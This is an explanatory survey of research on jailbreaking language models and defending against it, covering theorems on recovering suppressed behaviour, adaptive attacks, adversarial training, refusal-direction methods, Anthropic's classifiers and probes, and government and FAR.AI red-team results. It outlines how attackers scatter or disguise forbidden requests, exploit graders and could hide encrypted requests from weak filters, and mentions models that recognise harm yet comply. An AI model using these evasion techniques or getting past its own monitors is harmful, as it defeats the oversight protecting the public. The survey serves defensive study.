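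The estimates agreed fairly well with actual behaviour. For 30 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 full answers under each template and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the estimated probability and the observed rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. That is high enough to help decide what to test further, but it isn't enough to certify a model as safe. The estimates cover only the first eight tokens of a reply, and the tree leaves out rarer openings, which matter when an attacker tries thousands of times. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can't always get for commercial systems.

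### A theorem about behaviour that training leaves behind

If training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, an attacker might always be able to bring it back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of this claim. They describe a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has entered a prompt. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

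- Every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).
- The weight α is greater than zero, however small.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence raises the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under P₋ and P₊ by more than β on average.
- Whatever the prompt, the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.

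Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In the proof, each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component makes it more likely that the rest of the text comes from that component too, and the model predicts accordingly. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about 148. Four sentences raise the odds from a million to one against to about 485 to one in favour.

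The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In this example, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 1.4 sentences to the bound, and choosing the best of 100 answers adds 0.9 sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the bound roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

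Training could help the attacker in one respect. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for a chat version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback as for the version without that training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

#### Objections to applying it

The theorem requires a component of the model that remains consistently bad and distinguishable as the prompt grows. A non-zero probability of bad text is not enough, and real models may not divide so neatly. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component, so they substituted a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly. The ordinary chat model did lose its good behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. But the behaviours they tested were agreeableness and anti-immigration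 views, which are very different from dangerous technical help.

The theorem concerns the model's next sentence, but useful help with a weapon may need pages of correct instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that scoring whole paragraphs would extend the theorem to longer outputs, with different values of α and β. A model can also be willing to help without knowing how.

The main objection to applying the theorem to a deployed system is that an attacker may be unable to find a suitable prompt even if one exists. The theorem assumes a fixed model that the user can influence only through text of unlimited length. It leaves out account bans, separate classifiers and methods that alter the model's activations as it runs. Wolf and colleagues propose limiting prompt length and controlling activations as possible defences. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that refusal training alone can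 reduce p to zero, but it can't be used to estimate p.

### Why fixed tests make defences look strong

Researchers often test a defence on a public collection of old jailbreaks, which worked against some earlier model when they were published. Developers can train on these prompts or similar ones, so a low success rate may show only that the defence handles attacks its designers already knew about.

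If a defence blocks 99% of the wordings on a fixed list, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker can discard the wordings that fail and keep using the ones that work. The average success rate over the list can therefore be far lower than the success rate of the best prompt an attacker can find. For example, o1 refused every plain request, but adaptive attacks often succeeded against it.

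An automated attack is still a weak test of a defence if researchers run it with default settings and a small computing budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an evaluation must let the attacker study the defence and adapt to it. Their adapted attacks bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

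The attackers in that study used considerable resources, so the result shows that the defences could be broken, but not how well they protect against someone with only a few hours. A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old weakness.

### An early attempt to train failures away

Adversarial training finds inputs on which a model fails, adds them to the training data with the correct answers, and repeats. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use it to eliminate one category of content almost completely (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*).

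The system received three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any it scored as too likely to contain an injury. The adversarial training applied to the classifier, so the project tested how well a model can learn to recognise a category and did not involve a chatbot deciding whether to refuse. The researchers chose injuries because non-experts can easily recognise them.

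They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction, about 10% of which contained an injury. Passages that labellers marked "unsure" counted as injurious. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one the researchers trained a new classifier on all the types of data collected so far:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
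2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. After labelling, this added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary passages each time, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

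| Average time to find a failure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Three rounds of training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a sample of ten, the worst passage that fooled the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. One researcher rated these passages by eye, so this evidence is weaker than the timings.

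On ordinary text, the classifiers from before and after adversarial training each missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages, or about 0.1%. A test on ordinary text alone would not have shown the improvement. It would also have made the first classifier look nearly perfect, even though a contractor could get an injurious passage past it in 20 minutes.

That low error rate depended on a strict filter, which rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. The rejections did little harm, because the language model could write another sentence and readers rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far more annoying, because its users can't just ask a different question.

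#### Why failures remained

The contractors missed some kinds of failure. They tended to write borderline passages, especially against the later classifiers, while members of the research team who used other approaches found passages with more direct injuries. The classifier could learn only from the attacks it received, so a narrow group of attackers left it untrained on other kinds of attack.

Ziegler and colleagues also blame the classifier's limited understanding. Recognising an implied injury can require following a story and drawing inferences from it, which a small model does badly. They expected larger models to do much better but still to misunderstand some things. Today's models are far more capable, so the classifier's particular mistakes are weak evidence about current systems, but covering attacks that nobody has thought of is still a problem.

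### Adversarial training inside the model

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute when software has to search for a new attack at every step. One such method, R2D2, runs the model forwards about 2,566 times per step, compared with once in ordinary training. Disturbing the model's activations directly takes less compute than searching for words that would have the same effect.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) propose a method of this kind, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. As in Coalson and Hong's tests, the jailbreaks they tried weakened the refusal direction, and restoring its normal strength made the jailbreaks much less successful. Removing the direction during training could therefore imitate many attacks at once.

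In ReFAT, the model learns to refuse harmful requests while the direction is missing. Its loss has three parts:

L = −k E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)] − (1 − k) E[log P(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

Here k is the probability of removing the direction during a given step. The last part keeps the model helpful. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Fail-closed training, described earlier, also removes the directions found in previous rounds.

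The table shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests on which attacks succeeded, and the percentage of *XSTest* questions the model answered. "Continuous" means adversarial training that disturbs the model's representation of the input, and "latent" means latent adversarial training.

| Model and training | Optimised suffix | Automated rewording | Direction removed | *XSTest* answered | Forward/backward passes per step |
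|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1/1 |
| Llama 3 8B, R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566/6 |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11/11 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11/11 |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5/1 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 | – |
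| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 1.5/1 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 | – |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 88.7 | 1.5/1 |

ReFAT's clearest advantage is against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it trains on. Two other methods resisted optimised suffixes better on Llama, but they took several times as much compute. The paper's estimate that ReFAT takes about 1,700 times less compute than R2D2 matches a count of forward passes alone. Counting backward passes as well gives a factor of about 1,000. Scores on general tests fell only slightly, and the models did not start refusing many more safe questions. The result on safe questions may overstate the method's performance, since the training data included 150 *XSTest* questions other than those tested.

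Many of the attacks that still worked on Llama led it to reply in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using a more varied set. They ran the standard attacks with default settings, but an attacker who knew about ReFAT might look for an attack that doesn't affect the refusal direction. The attack success rates in the table are therefore probably closer to a minimum than a worst case.

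### Patching new bypasses quickly

A developer can also accept that some jailbreaks will work and try to block each one soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they gave a language model one or more successful examples, and it generated 1,000 similar attempts aimed at various harmful requests. They used these attempts, along with harmless requests, to build five kinds of filter.

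The best approach fine-tuned a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model. After one example of each strategy, the average attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for variants that the classifier was not trained on. Most of the benefit came from the generated attempts. Across both sets, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier was trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it was also trained on the generated attempts.

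Filters based on text patterns, a more flexible form of word list, also blocked the original strategies well but did much worse on the variants. The fine-tuned classifier refused few extra harmless requests, but the harmless requests in the test came from ordinary chat logs, and the test did not focus on ones that resemble attacks.

According to Peng and colleagues, patching is likely to help only if the developer can detect a new jailbreak and update the system before many people exploit the jailbreak. Their experiments assumed that someone could recognise harmful answers after the model had sent them, which is hard if an attacker uses a new method quietly. Patching suits harms that build up over many conversations, such as a long fraud campaign. It does little good if the first successful answer contains what someone needs to cause a catastrophe.

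They did not test attackers who knew how the patching worked. Such an attacker could save a good jailbreak for the request that matters most, so the developer would see no example of it before then.

### Whether finding and fixing converges

Redwood's results suggest that, at least for one category, each repair reduces the number of remaining failures rather than moving them somewhere else. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so most of its failures were old ones that training had not yet removed. Training on earlier types of attack also made the later, tool-assisted attack slower.

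But the project only doubled the time an attacker with the tool needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. Redwood's figures are consistent with further projects each doubling the time again or each adding another 13 minutes, and the long-term outlook depends on which happens. Raising the time to 1,000 hours would take about 11 more projects like Redwood's if each one doubled it, but about 4,600 if each one added 13 minutes.

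Research on image classifiers, which face a similar problem, gives little reason to expect steady doubling. Peng and colleagues cite an assessment that a decade of work and thousands of papers brought "limited progress" against deliberately altered images. The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because someone attacking a chatbot usually has to get readable, useful help with a particular task, and developers can watch for failed attempts.

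A new model can also bring back old failures or introduce new ones, and attackers can use better models to search for them. A developer therefore can't expect to find and fix every failure, but it can try to make the next one take more effort to find than it is worth to the attacker. Testers of commercial systems measure that effort in hours and dollars. For an open-weight model, the developer can do this only before release, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using the unpatched version.

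## Separate classifiers around the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a separate classifier that blocks forbidden requests and answers even if the main model does not refuse.

Many jailbreaks exploit a model's conflict between following instructions and refusing. A separate classifier doesn't have that conflict, because it only produces a score. An attacker needs a single prompt that gets past the classifier and also gets a useful answer from the main model. The classifier can also check the answer, which may be plainly harmful even when the request was well disguised.

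The developer can also replace a classifier without retraining the main model. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had tried fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

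They focused on universal jailbreaks because a trick that works on only one question is of limited use. A person without expertise needs detailed answers to many questions to make such a weapon, and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

Building the classifiers takes five steps:

1. Write the rules. A constitution lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry.
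2. Generate examples. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Vary the examples. Software translates and paraphrases them, changes the surrounding instructions and applies known jailbreak techniques, often several at once.
4. Train an input classifier on the requests and an output classifier on the answers, adding a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
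5. Set the thresholds. The researchers choose the scores at which the classifiers block text, aiming to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit.

For the spoiler rule, the forbidden list might include naming the murderer in *Heron Street*, and the permitted list might include discussing the author's style. The examples would then include the same questions in Polish, in slang and inside a made-up school assignment.

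The permitted list helped catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Including examples generated from it improved detection by more than 40%. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false alarms down, which lets more attacks through.

#### Stopping an answer midway

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes the threshold. During training, the estimate after token t is:

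p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω × (highest σ(z) so far)

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score after token t, and σ converts a score into a probability. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

Suppose the probabilities after each of the first three tokens of a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With ω at 0, the third estimate is 0.2 and the earlier spike is ignored. With ω at 1, the third estimate is 0.7, so training still penalises the spike. This matches what happens in use, where a threshold of 0.6 would have ended the answer at the second token. Using the highest score from the start of training made it unstable, so the researchers introduced it gradually.

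The output classifier can still stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, 117 of the answers it cut off already contained harmful information.

### What red-teamers achieved

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part. Each was offered up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

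The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They knew how the system was built and got feedback on their first submissions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but none answered more than five when the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader rather than the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

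Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts through different versions of the system. A model trained only to be helpful gave harmful answers to 16% of the prompts, and a model with refusal training did so for 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The first two rates understate how easily someone could jailbreak a model without classifiers, because the red-teamers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers.

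The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built classifiers for chemical weapons that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted topics. On a new set of automated jailbreaks, these classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But the red-teamers never attacked this version, so no single system in the paper has both an acceptable refusal rate and thousands of hours of human testing.

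The average also doesn't show how much more often the system wrongly flagged specialists' questions. It did so for 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

#### Partial answers over many steps

Incomplete protection may do more good than the count of answered questions suggests. Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their most successful red-teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions. If an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, the average chance of completing a step is:

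0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance that all 50 steps succeed is then about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰), compared with 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) for someone with an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. A real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again, which would make the classifiers much less effective than the calculation implies.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a longer harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, and the output classifier could not see the request that explained the disguise.

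Such disguises give the attacker less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when they were asked plainly, but only 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request as the model writes. In the *Heron Street* example, a reply about rain might look harmless by itself, but not beside a request that made rain a code for the gardener. This classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier's false alarms therefore use some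 computing time but don't cause refusals.

In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula that reads the activations the main model has already computed:

p_t = σ(w·h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of activations from every layer at token t. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. This resembles scoring an activation along a harmfulness direction, except that training chooses the direction to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

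Two adjustments made the probe much better. One averages its raw scores over 16 tokens in training, so that a single odd token can't trigger a block. The other gives the most weight to the points in an exchange where the probe is most confident of harm. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give intermediate scores to openings that harmful and harmless answers can share.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. Two safeguards help most when they fail on different inputs, and the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

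The table compares the four designs. A "serious bypass" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Compute cost (older pair = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038 |
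| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few serious bypasses to count. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The main model, the questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests.

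Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of work, but such a result depends heavily on who is looking. Participants in the third design's bounty programme also found none, while experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

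### Following refusal across the request

Anthropic's probe learns from labelled examples which activations matter. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead started by locating where refusal forms. They took pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake", and copied activations from the harmful request into the harmless one, a few layers and one token position at a time. They recorded which copies made the model refuse.

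Across 40 such pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. It then moved to deeper layers and weakened before the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory. The pattern matters for detecting jailbreaks because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added after a harmful request can suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it can't change activations at earlier tokens. Text placed before the request can still change them, and so can disguising the request by replacing the harmful word.

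The SALO detector reads activations from many tokens and several layers instead of only the last token. It caught more than 85% of attacks that add an optimised suffix and more than 97% of those that use one kind of automated rewording, although its training included neither kind of attack. Without a detector, Mistral 7B resisted only 44.6% and 3.2% of these attacks, respectively.

SALO reaches those detection rates at a loose threshold that also flags 10% of the safe questions in *XSTest*. These questions are deliberately confusing, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. Anthropic calibrated its classifiers to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Both kinds of probe require access to the model's activations.

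### Classifiers that read the policy when they run

Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples generated from the rules, so adding a category means generating new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead receive the written policy along with the text to classify. They generate reasoning about how the policy applies, then output a label.

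OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than those that can cover a new category after just a policy edit. It recommends considering classifiers trained on such data for complex risks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each text against several policies at once and scored a point only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, scored highest at 52.2%, so it still got at least one label wrong on nearly half of the texts. The strict scoring makes these results look worse than they are, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would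 score only about 47%.

Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content related to subjects such as biology, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. In some launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns about the risks, which is easier when changing a policy doesn't require retraining.

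A classifier of this kind is itself a language model, so an attacker could try to manipulate it through the text it reads. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the developer's instructions. The smaller safeguard model followed the developer's instructions 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. The test used a chat setting, which the safeguard models aren't intended for, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would change a classifier's label.

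### When forbidden requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and its classifier catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Forbidden requests stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Allowed requests stopped: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are forbidden, and five forbidden requests still get through.

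Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table assumes the classifier's scores for forbidden and allowed requests form two bell curves of the same width. Its second row is the example above.

| Allowed requests flagged (%) | Forbidden requests stopped (of 100) | Allowed requests stopped | Share of blocks that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
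| 0.1 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 85 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 68 | 100 | 40 |

Going from the second row to the first stops four more forbidden requests and about 90,000 more allowed ones. A developer might accept that for biological weapons, particularly if a flag only sends the user to a weaker model. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it added a classifier to Fable 5 after a reported bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

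Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Using two stages makes such a classifier practical to run, because the second stage, which needs more compute, checks only the requests that the first stage passes on. In a month-long trial, Anthropic's first-stage probe passed on 5.5% of requests. At that rate, the second stage would check 550,000 out of 10 million requests. At the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, the service would block about 5,000 of the 10 million.

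The 95% catch rate is also an average, so it overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

### A theorem about weak filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a small classifier can't recognise what the large model can understand. Everything described so far assumes that it can. The main theorem covers filters that check prompts, run much faster than the model they guard and have no access to its internals. For any varied source of harmless prompts, the paper constructs a model and a source of harmful prompts, and no such filter can tell those harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

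The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, however many processors the solver has. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. One version uses the function:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes, r is a random number smaller than n, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r, take the remainder and repeat this t times in sequence. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

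If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from n.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using a puzzle's solution as the key, and hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The constructed model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. If a fast filter could, the assumption that the puzzle is slow to solve would be false.

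#### How far the result reaches

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, since it exists to decode such prompts. The theorem doesn't show that any deployed model would do so, or give an error rate for ordinary jailbreaks. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took more than $60 million.

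The main theorem covers only filters that check prompts. A hidden request for a recipe could still produce a readable recipe, which an output classifier could block. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for filters that check outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model. This result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise in the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

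A developer could also avoid the main theorem by using a filter as powerful as the model. That would roughly double the computation needed, and the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was reliable. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would keep the untrusted model if a trusted one of equal ability were available.

They conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. The proof does support putting some judgement inside the model. In their construction, only the model uses enough computation to decrypt the request, so judging it takes the least computation inside the model, after decryption and before the answer. A model trained to refuse could in principle do this, and a probe on its activations might help.

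The theorem rules out one way of catching the hidden request, but it doesn't show that judgement inside the model works. The model in the proof decrypts the request and obeys it. In the self-jailbreaking experiments, real models did something similar when they described requests as harmful and answered them anyway.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Like a model trained to refuse, a classifier has to learn a category from examples and recognise it in forms the examples didn't cover, so it can fail in the same ways. The attacks that scattered or disguised a request exploited gaps in what the first classifiers could recognise, and the false alarms on graduate chemistry are a form of over-refusal. A classifier also can't tell who is asking. After Anthropic's August update, Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from legitimate researchers.

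The problem is easier for a classifier, though, because it covers one narrow category and doesn't also have to be helpful to the user. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers worked best when they started from a model with only pretraining. Models already trained to be helpful and harmless gave worse results, probably because the broad definition of harm they had learned conflicted with the narrow one the researchers wanted. A developer can also adjust a classifier's threshold in minutes, but can't adjust a trained refusal that quickly.

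Classifiers therefore supplement the main model's trained judgement but don't replace it. They cover only the few categories that justify running them, and the main model handles everything else. The best version also depends on the model it guards. In Anthropic's final system, the combined score gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe, which relies on the main model's own activations to represent the harm, and 0.45 to the separate classifier.

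## What tests of deployed systems have found

Outside testers of a commercial service usually attack the trained model and the classifiers around it together, and often can't tell which stopped them. Developers can also test the model with the classifiers switched off. A good score on that test doesn't mean that the service is secure, and the service may be secure even if the model is easy to jailbreak.

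### Expert hours

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines a strong universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests and produces answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute's experts found a jailbreak in every system they tested. To measure how hard the jailbreaks were to find, the institute also recorded how long the experts took. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, they took 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. In a second test, on a system released six months after the first, they took over seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

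Expert time measures the work needed to reach the first reliable success. It doesn't count the expert's years of practice, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also doesn't measure the effort later users need, since they can copy the jailbreak if the expert publishes it.

The roughly 40-fold increase comes from comparing just two systems, and the 10-minute figure depends heavily on a public vulnerability that the developer had not fixed. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can make an expert's task much harder, but weak evidence of a trend. Even the longer time, seven hours, is only about one working day. The institute attributes the progress to better safety training, added monitoring and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

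### Biological misuse and other categories

The strongest safeguards protect against biological misuse. The institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of request, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, one of its researchers, gives the time needed for a jailbreak as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

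This is partly because developers often build a monitor for one category, which leaves the others with only the model's trained refusal. Blocking some categories also affects more legitimate users than blocking others. Few people need detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, so a developer can block such requests broadly, but blocking questions about software flaws hinders the programmers who fix them.

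The system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model and its safeguards, shows a similar difference. The monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in one test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in another. OpenAI chose difficult examples for both sets, but one set may be harder than the other, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Capability and robustness

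A more capable model might be expected to see through more attacks. The UK AI Security Institute checked this by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. It summarised the relationship with R², which measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from the other:

R² = 1 − (variation that the line leaves unexplained) / (total variation)

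Differences in models' science scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097).

The figure shows that a buyer can't judge a model's security from its general ability. Because these models had different safeguards, it doesn't isolate the effect of making one model more capable and changing nothing else. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences.

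Greater capability in the main model can help an attacker. If the main model understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, the attacker and the main model can exchange forbidden material that the monitor can't read. Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters describes an extreme version of this problem.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Expert testing is slow and hard to repeat in the same way on several models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, automated most of the work. In June and July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues sent the same set of attacks to flagship models from four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They used the companies' own programming interfaces, so they tested the hosted systems and not just the models.

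The researchers started with 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the main types of attack, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the blocks that tend to work best.

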